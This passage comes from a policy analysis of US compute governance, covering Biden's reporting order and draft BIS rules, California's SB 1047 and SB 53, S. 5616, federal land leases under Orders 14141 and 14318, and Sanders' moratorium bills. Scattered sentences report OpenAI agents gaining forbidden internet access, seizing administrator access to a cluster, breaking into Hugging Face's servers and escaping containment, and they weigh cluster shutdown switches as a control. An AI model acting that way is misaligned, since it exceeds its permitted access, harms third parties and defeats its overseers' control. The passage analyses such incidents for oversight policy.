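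As chips improve, a fixed limit in megawatts allows more computing power, while a fixed limit in FLOP/s covers smaller and smaller sites. The FLOP/s threshold in Biden's order would now cover sites that use Rubin chips at 8-bit precision and fit under the 25 MW caps many towns have adopted. The order required the Commerce Department to update the threshold regularly, which would have kept the number of owners who had to report manageable.

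### What the Commerce Department collected

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. A cloud company that owned a large cluster but trained no models of its own might not have received the survey. The Defense Production Act generally forbids the department to publish the answers, so outsiders cannot tell how much the department learned about clusters.

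The September 2024 draft would have made the survey a regular duty. A company would have had to notify BIS each quarter if it planned, within the next six months, to start a training run above $10^{26}$ operations or acquire a cluster above $10^{20}$ operations a second. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report could have stopped only after confirming this for seven quarters in a row.

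BIS also changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. Machines in two buildings with a fast enough link between them would have counted as one cluster, which would have made it harder to avoid the duty by spreading hardware over several sites.

The topics that the draft required the questions to cover all concern models: how the company trains them, who holds the weights, what the tests found and how safe the models are. The list omits a cluster's location and computing power, which Biden's order required companies to report, and the name of the cluster's user. BIS could have added these, since the list was only a minimum. But an owner that rented out its whole cluster would have received questions mostly about its customers' models.

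BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 330 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time, which is a small burden for a company that can afford 100,000 AI chips.

Some public comments raised objections other than the burden of reporting. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the compute thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. This objection is serious for models, because compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. It matters less for clusters, because the government wanted to know about the hardware itself.

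*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, recommended creating a way for company staff and outsiders to report voluntarily to the government. The draft rule relied on official answers from the company, and the people who write them may not know what a particular team has seen. Voluntary reporting might have helped in May 2026, when a team inside OpenAI noticed its agents' forbidden internet access weeks before the breach at Hugging Face.

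Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows that the agency's spring 2025 agenda still listed the rule under "final rule stage". Agencies often carry old entries forward, so this is weak evidence that BIS meant to issue it. The power to collect the information comes from the Defense Production Act, so a later president could use it again as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

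The order was revoked just as models were beginning to cross the threshold. In September 2024, BIS wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". In the month after the revocation, xAI released Grok 3, which was far above the threshold.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Biden's order also covered foreigners who rent computing power in the United States. BIS proposed a separate rule on these rentals on 29 January 2024. The proposal covered providers of "infrastructure as a service", the cloud companies that rent out processing power, storage and networks on which customers run their own software.

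According to the law firm Blank Rome, the rule would require cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run a customer identification programme, similar to the checks that banks make. The Commerce Department could restrict or prohibit access for particular foreign customers or countries. Cloud companies would also have to report any foreign customer known to be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

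A provider could not avoid reporting by deliberately ignoring the facts. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the rule gave "knowledge" the same broad meaning it has in the export controls. The duty also covered transactions that "could result" in such training, so a provider had to report even if it was not sure what the customer was doing.

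Biden's order required foreign resellers to record each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses they logged in from. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* describes further burdens for the providers, including audits, government approval of their identification programmes and possible criminal penalties.

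BIS did not adopt the rule before Biden left office. In AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, and the entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists Biden's order as defunct.

The cloud rule was based only partly on Biden's order. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that it also carried out Executive Order 13984, which Trump issued in January 2021, at the end of his first term. That order supports the identity checks. The reports on AI training came from Biden's order, so BIS would probably need a new legal basis for them. The customer checks that BIS did adopt in November 2026 apply to data centres abroad.

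The cloud rule would have revealed little about frontier training in the United States even if BIS had finished it, because most leading developers are American and providers would not have had to identify them.

### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, removed that limit. The bill mostly bound developers, but one section applied to anyone who operated a computing cluster, which it defined in nearly the same way as Biden's order. The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing resources to train a "covered model", meaning a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of over $100 million, or a version of such a model that a developer had modified at great expense.

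For customers on this scale, foreign or American, the operator needed written procedures to:

- establish who the customer was, its business purpose, its means of payment and its contact details
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- repeat the checks before each further use on that scale
- record the internet addresses and times at which the customer gained access
- keep its records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
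- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models

Of these measures, the shutdown duty came closest to using the hardware as a safety control. The bill required the operator to be able to stop a run but did not say when it had to do so. An operator that saw only power use and network traffic would rarely have known that a model was behaving dangerously, and would mostly have acted when the customer, or perhaps a court, asked it to.

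A shutdown switch held by a separate cluster owner could still be useful. When OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026, such a switch would have given the company's staff another way to end the run, if they had decided to use it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His veto message mentions the companies that provide computing power when it describes the bill, but his objections are about the models. He warned that the bill could create a false sense of security because he thought small, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system is used in a high-risk setting or handles sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system.

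These arguments are stronger against the developers' duties than against the operator's. A customer check does not stop a harmless model from reaching the public, so it matters less if the threshold catches some harmless models. The argument about high-risk settings does not apply to training, because a developer can train and test a model without releasing it, as OpenAI did with its prototype.

### The case for know-your-customer duties

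The standard argument for making cloud companies identify their customers comes from Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They take the idea from banking, where the law requires banks to verify their clients' identities. A compute provider would do the same for customers above a threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

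Egan and Heim see several advantages in adding a know-your-customer duty for compute providers to controls on chip sales. A restricted company can rent chips it is not allowed to buy, and the duty would close that route. The government could also base limits on how much computing a customer uses. If a customer turned out to be dangerous, the provider could cut off access at once, whereas a seller can do little about a chip it has already shipped. The reports could warn officials of a sudden advance by a developer they had not been watching.

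A provider can do much of this without looking at the customer's data or code. It knows how many chips the customer has rented and for how long, because it sends the bill. That gives an upper limit on the size of a training run:

$$C_{\max} = N \times F \times T$$

A customer who rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days could perform at most $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP at 16-bit precision. That is above the threshold, so the provider should ask what the chips are for. At a realistic utilisation of 40 percent, the total would be $6.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, below the threshold. Billing records alone therefore produce some false alarms, and they cannot distinguish training from inference. This is why SB 1047 required both an identity check and an assessment of intent.

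A cloud provider may not be able to check what a customer says about its AI models. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), i2Coalition, an association of companies that run the internet's infrastructure, argued that the federal cloud rule should let providers rely on customers' own certifications about their models. This would protect the confidentiality of customers' work and make the duty easy to meet. But if the provider only passes on the developer's statement, the government learns little that it could not have learned by asking the developer directly. A better compromise would be to accept the certification and compare it with the billing records.

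### Objections to the duties

Privacy is the most common objection to identity checks, and it is a strong one when the checks cover every small customer. The proposed federal identification programme applied to foreign customers generally, including those who rented a single server for a website. SB 1047 applied only to uses large enough to train a covered model, and it let an operator accept a company's contact details instead of an individual's.

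A training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the customer would pay nearly $140 million. A provider that rents out computing on that scale negotiates a contract and checks that the customer can pay, so it already knows most of what SB 1047 would have made it record. Requiring those records would therefore add little cost and reduce privacy only slightly.

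They could grow, though, if lawmakers left the threshold alone. The same run takes about 17 million chip-hours on Rubin GPUs at 16-bit precision, and better chips will reduce that number further. A duty that now covers a handful of developers could eventually reach universities and ordinary businesses. Raising the threshold would prevent this but might exclude dangerous models that developers can by then train with less compute.

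A customer could also split a run between providers, so that each one saw an amount below the threshold. Splitting slows training because the sites must exchange data over long distances, but it is possible. Only an authority that received reports from all the providers could add up the parts, but SB 1047 left the records with each operator until the attorney general asked for them.

The most serious gap is that many of the largest developers own their clusters. SB 1047's duties for cluster operators depended on having a customer, so they would not have covered xAI's training of Grok 3 on its own cluster, Colossus. The duties would have covered the same chips once the owner leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a competitor. The owner would then have had to identify Anthropic, record its purpose and be able to stop its work.

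The bill's other sections would have applied to xAI as a developer, so only an independent check would have been missing. But that check is the main thing a duty on cluster owners can add. When a developer owns its cluster, only a government inspector or an outside auditor could provide it. With a duty to report the cluster itself, as in Biden's order, an inspector would at least know where the cluster is.

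### Senate bill S. 5616

Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan proposed putting that reporting duty into statute. Their bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department with an authorised budget of $50 million. The office would have dealt only with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

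The bill defines a "covered data center" as a set of physically co-located machines with a theoretical maximum of $10^{20}$ integer or floating-point operations per second, "including" machines on a network faster than 100 gigabits a second for training frontier models. Biden's order made a fast network a condition, but the word "including" means the bill might also cover a building full of machines without a fast network, even though it would be poorly suited to training. The bill does not specify a number format or exclude sparsity, so an owner of 25,000 H100s could not be sure whether the duty applied.

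Owners of such data centres would have had to report their name and each site's location to the office. Section 8 contains this duty, and section 5 requires the office to set up the reporting procedure. Owners would not have had to report the computing power, the number of chips or the company using them. Journalists and satellite analysts already publish the location and owner of many sites, so the main benefit would have been a complete official list.

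Section 5 would also have imposed a know-your-customer duty on cloud companies and on sellers of AI chips covered by export controls. They would have had to collect and keep each customer's name, its internet address, the place of use and the identity of its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. They would also have had to report customers who could endanger national security.

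These checks applied only to "foreign persons", so they would not have covered American developers. Under the bill's definitions, a company organised under American law is a US person even if its owner is foreign. A Chinese company could therefore have rented a cluster through an American subsidiary without triggering the checks.

Section 5 is much stricter about models. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to test it with an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results. The office could then have reviewed the model within 90 days and prohibited its release if the dangers were not sufficiently reduced. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years, and other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day. A data-centre owner that failed to report would have faced the same daily fine.

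The office could block a release, but the bill gave it no power to stop training. The senators wanted standards for red-team testing during development, yet their definition of a covered model included only those "accessible to users in the United States". A developer could have argued that an internal prototype did not qualify until it had users. However, the bill defined a developer to include anyone who takes steps to start a training run, which suggests that a model could be covered before it had users. It is therefore unclear whether the bill would have covered OpenAI's prototype.

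S. 5616 would have given one office a list of large data centres and a set of test results for large models, but would not have required anyone to record which data centre each model was trained in. Senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed in committee.

| Duty | Order 14110 and its draft rules | SB 1047 | S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner reports the cluster's location | Yes | No | Yes |
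| Owner reports its computing power | Yes | No | No |
| Provider identifies foreign customers | Yes | For large uses | Yes |
| Provider identifies American customers | No | For large uses | No |
| Operator can shut down a customer's run | No | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Revoked, January 2025 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Lapsed, January 2025 |

No column in the table contains all five duties. A regulator would need the reports from Biden's order, together with the checks and the shutdown duty from California, to know where a large training run is happening, who is responsible for it and how to stop it.

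### The state laws on developers

The laws that states have since adopted do not cover the operator. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto, applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from using models internally.

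Developers must also report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which partly provides at the state level the reporting route for staff that IAPS had asked for federally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

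SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's section on cluster operators. It does not require a cloud company to identify a frontier developer, ask what it is training or be able to stop it. The law mentions a computing cluster only in its plan for CalCompute, a public facility that would give researchers access to computing power. SB 1047 contained a similar plan.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to developers. It requires large developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That department already supervises banks, which must identify their customers, but the act does not require compute providers to do the same. Illinois's SB 315 likewise places its duties on frontier developers.

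Lawmakers probably dropped the operators' duties, which Newsom had not criticised in his veto message, because the later laws are mostly about transparency. A developer can publish a safety framework and report an incident, but a cloud company has no model of its own to describe. Leaving the operators out also meant one fewer group opposing the bills.

Laws that regulate only developers cover companies that own their clusters, which customer checks cannot do. They also put the duty on the party that knows most about the model. But the state has to rely on what the developer notices and discloses, with no separate record from the site to compare it against.

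Anthropic, for example, uses chips at Colossus 1 that SpaceXAI owns. SB 53 requires each company to publish a safety framework and report incidents for its own models. But SpaceXAI, as the owner of the chips, does not have to tell California who its customer is, how much computing the customer has used or whether anyone could shut it down.

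## Model evaluation as a condition for leasing federal land

The federal government owns a lot of land and can write lease conditions that no statute imposes on data centres elsewhere. President Biden tried this in Executive Order 14141, which he signed on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), offered companies federal land for frontier training sites on the condition that they secure their models and help the government evaluate them. President Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 and replaced it with an order that requires no evaluations.

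### Which sites and which bidders

Order 14141 covered "frontier AI data centers", which it defined as data centres used mainly for AI that a company could use, within a reasonable time, to develop a model roughly matching or surpassing the state of the art in performance or training compute. Executive Order 14110, Biden's earlier order on reporting, had set a fixed threshold for clusters. The new definition contained no number, so it would have tracked the state of the art without anyone updating it.

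But the definition is hard to apply because it doesn't include a number. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. A site with 100 MW of computing equipment, all of it H100s, would need about 200 days for a run of that size, and a 1,000 MW site would need about 20. The larger site clearly qualifies, but officials would have had to decide whether 200 days is a reasonable time. The definition does handle mixed use well. It depends on what a site can do, so a company could not avoid the label by promising to use the chips only for inference.

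The Defense and Energy Departments each had until 28 February 2025 to find, if possible, at least three suitable sites on their own land. Under the order, they were to prefer places with level ground, fast telecommunications and high-voltage lines nearby, and little effect on local communities. They were also to prefer areas not at risk of persistently failing federal air standards, a criterion that would have counted against Memphis because of its ozone readings.

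The departments also had to invite bids by 31 March and announce the winners by 30 June. Federal agencies would try to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025, so that the winners could start building by 1 January 2026 and run the sites at full capacity by the end of 2027.

Each bidder had to submit a plan describing the frontier training it proposed to do at the site. Officials in Loudoun County and Texas never ask for such a plan. The bidder also had to propose lab-security measures, including rules on who and what could enter. But the order let the two secretaries drop any of these requirements they thought did not serve national security or the public interest.

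The secretaries would then choose among bidders using at least 16 criteria, such as financing, labour standards, the skill of the AI staff and plans to commercialise the resulting models. The criterion closest to model safety was the "safety and security measures" proposed for the site. No criterion covered a bidder's record of testing its models, although a general clause on national security would have let the secretaries consider it.

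### The lease terms

The order listed ten sets of terms for the leases. Seven of them concerned construction, energy, money and industrial policy:

| Subject | What the leaseholder would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Schedule | Aim to start building by 1 January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027 |
| Power | Buy enough new clean power to match the site's use hour by hour |
| Costs | Pay for environmental reviews, transmission lines, decommissioning and the market value of the land |
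| Investors | Report sources of capital and limit the role of anyone the government objected to on security grounds |
| Spare computing | Plan to offer capacity not needed for frontier training to start-ups and small firms |
| Other clean energy | Explore options such as geothermal power and the use of waste heat |
| Chips | Buy an appropriate share of advanced chips made in the United States, or plan to qualify such chips for use |

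The other three terms concerned the models and their security. The first required the leaseholder to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security to protect everything developed, used or stored at the site, including model weights. The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, would help choose the standards and write new guidelines for frontier training.

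The order defined lab-security measures as steps to protect a data centre against unauthorised access, or against threats to its operation or the integrity of the information in it. The definition did not require the threat to be a person, so an AI agent that gained administrator access to a cluster, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, would fit. The same agents' break-in at Hugging Face fits less well, because the target was another company's servers.

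The second term required anyone who owned or operated a frontier data centre on federal land to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute for "collaborative research and evaluations". These would assess national-security and other significant risks from models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site". The term was broader than a rule on releases or training, because it would have covered both an unreleased prototype like OpenAI's and a model trained elsewhere that a company only tested on the site.

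Leaseholders had to take part in regular assessments of the national-security implications of models developed on federal sites. They also had to give the government access to those models for national-security work, at or below market prices. The government would therefore have been assessing models it also wanted to use.

### What a bad evaluation could have changed

The AI Safety Institute would have evaluated the models together with the companies, but the order set no date for a first test and did not require one before training, during training or before release. The national-security assessments had to be repeated regularly, but the order did not specify an interval.

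It also had no clause that would end a lease or stop a training run after a bad result. The department could have withheld land from a company that refused to sign the memorandum, because signing was a lease term. But if a company signed, cooperated and learned that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would have kept its lease and could have continued training.

The order did provide for penalties related to hardware. It required the Defense Department to issue regulations within a year setting stricter safeguards for computing equipment on its sites, and the Energy Department to impose the same requirements as far as the law allowed. A leaseholder could therefore have been penalized for poorly protected servers, but not for what the servers produced. Trump revoked the order before the regulations were due.

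Biden left it to the two departments to draft the leases, so they could have added a right to suspend work after a bad evaluation. That right would have mattered because a memorandum of understanding often records an intention to cooperate and creates few enforceable duties.

The terms also did not necessarily bind tenants. They applied to "non-Federal parties", which the order defined as private companies under contract with the Defense or Energy Department. The order expressly allowed the owner of a site, its operator and the companies working there to be different. If the leaseholder rented its chips to an AI developer, the developer might have had no contract with the government. The leaseholder would have had to promise access to models it did not possess, and then obtain that access through its own contract with the developer.

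### Special compute zones

While Biden's order was still in force, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argued that the government should offer developers more and ask for more in return. It proposed "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. Five gigawatts was then about 50 times the size of the largest clusters and is now about five times the power of the computing equipment at Amazon's New Carlisle site.

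The government would help finance new power plants and speed up permits, partly by using the Defense Production Act. The companies would commit to much stronger security against theft by foreign governments. IFP sees the companies' present weak security as a market failure. If one developer spends the money and time needed to keep out China's best state-backed hackers, it risks falling behind competitors that do not. The public bears much of the harm if a model is stolen, so each company spends less on security than the public would want. Companies also lack the necessary expertise and need help from the intelligence agencies.

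IFP chose energy as the incentive because developers need it urgently. It puts the capital cost of an H100 data centre at about $45,000 per GPU, or $11,250 a year over four years, and electricity at only 5 percent of that. Cheaper power therefore makes little difference to a developer, but delays are expensive. On IFP's figures, a 100 MW site with 49,000 to 57,000 H100s loses roughly $50 million for every month that finished equipment waits for a connection. For 5 gigawatts, the loss is about $2.5 billion a month. These are upper estimates because they assume that the owner has already paid for the equipment and cannot use the chips elsewhere. Even so, they suggest that a developer would accept quite demanding conditions to get power a few months earlier.

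IFP criticized Order 14141 for lacking a full plan to speed up permits or address the shortage of gas turbines, for insisting on clean energy, and for setting security requirements too weak to stop the most capable thieves. IFP wanted Trump to issue a new order that would correct all three problems.

The security measures in this bargain mainly protect against theft, so they would not stop an owner from releasing a dangerous model. But some of them would also help contain AI agents. Restricting and logging a cluster's internet connections makes it harder to copy weights out and harder for an agent to escape the way OpenAI's agents did.

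### Executive Order 14318

Trump's replacement, Executive Order 14318, met IFP's wishes on permits and energy but not on security. It revoked Biden's order in a single sentence, which removed the evaluation and security terms along with the clean-power rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) explained the revocation by objecting to "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion).

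Under the text published by the White House, a project qualifies for help in any of four ways:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending
- it adds more than 100 MW of electric load
- it protects national security
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it

Almost every data-centre project qualifies by size, because the order's definition covers only projects of more than 100 MW. The other routes matter more for the supporting projects the order also covers, such as power lines, gas turbines and chip factories. Sponsors do not have to describe the models that anyone will train.

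The National Environmental Policy Act normally makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major decisions. Order 14318 directs them to use and create "categorical exclusions", which exempt kinds of projects that normally have no significant effect. Federal loans or grants that cover less than half of a project's cost presumably don't trigger a review either. The order also tells the Environmental Protection Agency to change its rules, including those under the Clean Air Act, to help speed up permits. It directs wildlife agencies to assess ten years of common construction work in one consultation instead of project by project.

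The Interior and Energy Departments must offer sites on their land, and the Defense Department may lease land on military bases "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection means the safety of the base and its personnel. This is the order's only security condition for leasing land, and it is unrelated to the models.

### The land offered since 2025

In July 2025, the Department of Energy selected four sites for AI data centres from the 16 it had identified that April. It first invited bids in September, after Trump had revoked Order 14141, so it never invited bids under Biden's conditions.

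| Site | Land | Dates and selections |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | about 44,000 acres | Bids due 7 November 2025; selection expected 19 December 2025 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | about 245 acres | Bids due 1 December 2025 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 3,103 acres | Amentum selected in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Paducah, Kentucky | about 785 acres | Brookfield selected in July 2026 to lease land and run the campus |

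The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* offered long-term leases in Idaho that applicants would fund entirely themselves. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* puts the area at up to 100,000 acres. Applicants must find their own power, water rights and fibre connection, but projects have no minimum size. The department expects to use categorical exclusions liberally. According to Holland & Knight (2025), applicants may discuss providing the department with computing resources.

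The terms at Oak Ridge include some screening of the bidder. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) prohibits "entities of concern", has rules on disclosing foreign connections, and provides for a due-diligence review covering research, technology and economic security. Biden's order required leaseholders to report their investors for a similar purpose. The department's stated objectives for Oak Ridge include secure infrastructure for training and inference, support for the neighbouring national laboratory and low risk to the government, but not model evaluation.

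The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the Savannah River offer for the Energy Department, said it would judge proposals on technological readiness, finances and plans for obtaining permits (NNSA 2025). It chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease for a 1 GW data centre with about 2 GW of generation on the site. The agency said any agreement would depend on "safety and security evaluations", among other approvals (NNSA 2026). Because this is a nuclear site, these probably cover the project and the land, and the agency did not mention models.

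At Paducah, the investment company Brookfield would run a 1.8 GW campus, and the energy company NextEra would build 2 GW of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts private investment at more than $100 billion and gives 2031 as the expected end of construction. The announcement mentions no condition on models or laboratory security. The department calls this a partnership, but Brookfield says the project still depends on negotiating and signing the final documents.

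If the 1.8 GW includes cooling, the Paducah campus could finish a $10^{26}$ FLOP run in about three days with H100s, so it is the kind of site Biden had in mind. But neither Brookfield nor Amentum develops frontier models, so the tenant gap in Order 14141 would have mattered at both sites. Brookfield would have signed the memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, while an AI developer renting the campus would have held the models.

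The programme fell behind Biden's schedule even after his conditions were removed. He wanted winners chosen by June 2025 and full operation by the end of 2027. The selections at Savannah River and Paducah came about a year late, and Paducah will reach full operation more than three years late. His dates may never have been realistic, so the delays do not show that the conditions would have been harmless.

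### The case for and against conditional permission

Conditional permission is attractive mainly because the government needs little new power to compel anyone. The Atomic Energy Act already lets the Department of Energy lease its land, and a company that signs a lease agrees to its terms. At Oak Ridge, the department says that federal property is not subject to local zoning, although it will coordinate with local governments. A developer can therefore avoid a county hearing, which matters more now that Loudoun and many other places have restricted data centres. A federal lease also avoids the problems of timing, expertise and distant harm that a county would face if it imposed the same condition.

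But the method only works on companies that want the land. A developer will accept conditions costing $K$ only if the federal site is still at least as good as its best alternative:

$$K \leq V_f - V_a$$

Here $V_f$ is the value of the federal site without conditions and $V_a$ is the value of the best site available elsewhere. If a 100 MW cluster can start running six months earlier on federal land, the difference could be as much as $300 million by IFP's figures. The combined cost of all the conditions has to fit within that sum. Biden's order also asked for clean power, American chips and spare computing for small firms, which would have used up some of what developers were willing to spend and left less for security and evaluation. An administration that cared most about model safety would do better to ask for less of these other things.

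Order 14318 offers the same benefit without conditions. A developer that can lease land at Oak Ridge or Paducah without promising evaluations has no reason to agree to evaluations for a similar federal site. In the formula, $V_a$ rises to $V_f$ and the most the government can ask for falls to zero. A state with plenty of power and few local restrictions can have much the same effect, and so can private gas turbines.

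The companies that accept the condition may also be mostly those that already share their models with government testers, since they would give up little by signing. A developer that wanted to avoid testing would build on private land. The largest sites in Epoch AI's ranking, at New Carlisle, Memphis and Abilene, are all on private land, so an evaluation condition on federal leases would have covered none of them.

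Enforcement would be difficult even with a willing leaseholder. A department that has promised thousands of jobs will hesitate to cancel a $100 billion project over one test result, and the developer knows this. Smaller sanctions would be more credible. In a phased lease like the one NNSA is negotiating at Savannah River, the government could make the next phase of construction depend on evaluations of models already trained there. Officials would also be more likely to use a right to pause one training run than a right to cancel the lease, because a pause would harm the leaseholder less.

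The conditions would also last longer in a signed lease than in an executive order. Trump could cancel Biden's order with one sentence, but that would not by itself have changed contracts that companies had already signed. The leases at Savannah River and Paducah are still under negotiation, so the Energy Department could ask for evaluations there without waiting for Congress. Congress would have to pass a law to impose the same duty on a developer that builds on its own land.

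## Two Senate bills: halting construction and licensing training

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced two bills in 2026 that would bind companies on private land as well as federal land. S. 4214, introduced in March, would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre. S. 5493, introduced in September, would stop companies from training advanced models until a new federal department had set rules for them. Their House companion bills are H.R. 9442 and H.R. 10538, respectively. Congress has passed neither.

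### Which sites S. 4214 covers

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) defines an AI data centre as the buildings, equipment and "other stationary items" on one site, or on connected sites, that one company or its affiliates own or operate. The site must also either be used to develop or operate AI models "at scale" or pass an equipment test. It passes that test if its power capacity or peak load exceeds 20 MW and it can either deliver 20 kW to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

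The equipment test is a sensible way to recognise AI hardware. Two eight-GPU H100 servers have a combined rating of 20.4 kW, so any building above 20 MW that can power both in one rack qualifies. Racks of ordinary servers usually need far less. A warehouse of hard disks would therefore not meet the definition, although many of the local caps of 20 to 25 MW would block it. The test also covers some sites that don't train models, such as a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather simulations. An inspector could apply the test by looking at the power cables and cooling pipes.

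Applying the use test requires finding out what a site's computers are doing, and the bill sets no numerical threshold for "at scale". The use test matters most for smaller sites. With NVIDIA's Rubin chips, a 20 MW site can finish a $10^{26}$ FLOP training run in about 90 days at 16-bit precision, so a developer could train a frontier model at a site just below the power limit, which only the use test would cover. Both tests treat training and inference alike, so an owner could not avoid coverage by promising to use the chips only for customers' queries.

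Because the definition includes connected sites and affiliates, officials could plausibly count xAI's Colossus 2 and its power plant across the state line as one AI data centre. But xAI has argued in court that the plant's turbines are mobile, and it could use the same argument to claim that they are not "stationary items".

### What would stop, and for how long

The bill would ban anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data centre from the day it became law. Work on Brookfield's campus in Paducah, which the company expects to finish in 2031, would have to stop at whatever stage it had reached.

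The bill does not define "upgrading", so it is unclear whether replacing old chips with faster ones counts. Replacing H100s with Rubin GPUs can more than double a site's computing speed without using more power. The bill's definition of a data centre includes server racks, so exchanging old racks for faster ones looks like an upgrade. Owners would probably call it maintenance, since chips wear out and manufacturers stop selling old models. On the owners' reading, computing capacity would keep growing throughout the moratorium.

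The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that ensured the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics, partly through policies to prevent job losses.
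- New and upgraded AI data centres do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- Affected communities can approve or reject each project.
- The data centres receive no government subsidies and create union jobs.

One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

Only the condition on product approval concerns model safety. Congress would have to create an approval system before construction could resume, but companies would need approval only to release a product. Even with every condition met, a company could train and test an internal prototype like OpenAI's without approval.

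The other conditions are very broad. A data centre that runs on gas turbines adds to climate change however well its owner controls the exhaust, and no one has a proven policy for preventing job losses from AI. If read strictly, these conditions could keep the moratorium in force for many years after a working safety regime exists.

One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium with a law that met none of its conditions. The conditions are better understood as a bargaining position. Companies can now keep building while Congress fails to agree on AI rules. S. 4214 would stop them until Congress agreed, giving the industry a strong reason to accept a law it now has reason to delay.

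### Reports and inspections

The Energy Department would send Congress a report every quarter and publish it online. For each AI data centre, the report would have to include at least:

- the financial vehicles involved in its operation
- its water use
- its energy use and infrastructure needs
- its greenhouse gas emissions on and off the site, with air-quality readings from the site boundary
- its wastewater and heat output
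- its cooling chemicals
- its noise levels
- its workers' wages and benefits
- the number of temporary and permanent jobs
- its agreements on land, utilities or with government bodies
- a certification that it has used no federal, state or local subsidies

The list covers nearly everything that residents in Loudoun County, Memphis and Texas have argued about. Residents would learn much more than they can now. The item on agreements could also reveal the non-disclosure agreements that developers sign with local governments.

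The list does not include models, training runs, chips, tenants or safety tests. The Energy Secretary could add some of them, since the eleven items are a minimum. The item on financial vehicles would reveal lenders and shell companies, but not an AI developer that rents computing time from the owner, because the developer is a customer.

Many existing sites also could not supply the last item on the list because states have given them tax breaks. The bill does not specify what would happen to a site that failed to certify.

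The Energy Secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers and inspect sites. No local permitting agency has powers this strong over the computers inside a building. To find out whether an owner had upgraded, an inspector would need to know which chips were there before and after. Enforcing the moratorium could therefore produce a record of the chips at each site, which the list of report items does not include. The powers extend only to the moratorium and the reports, so an inspector would have no basis for requesting the results of a model's safety tests.

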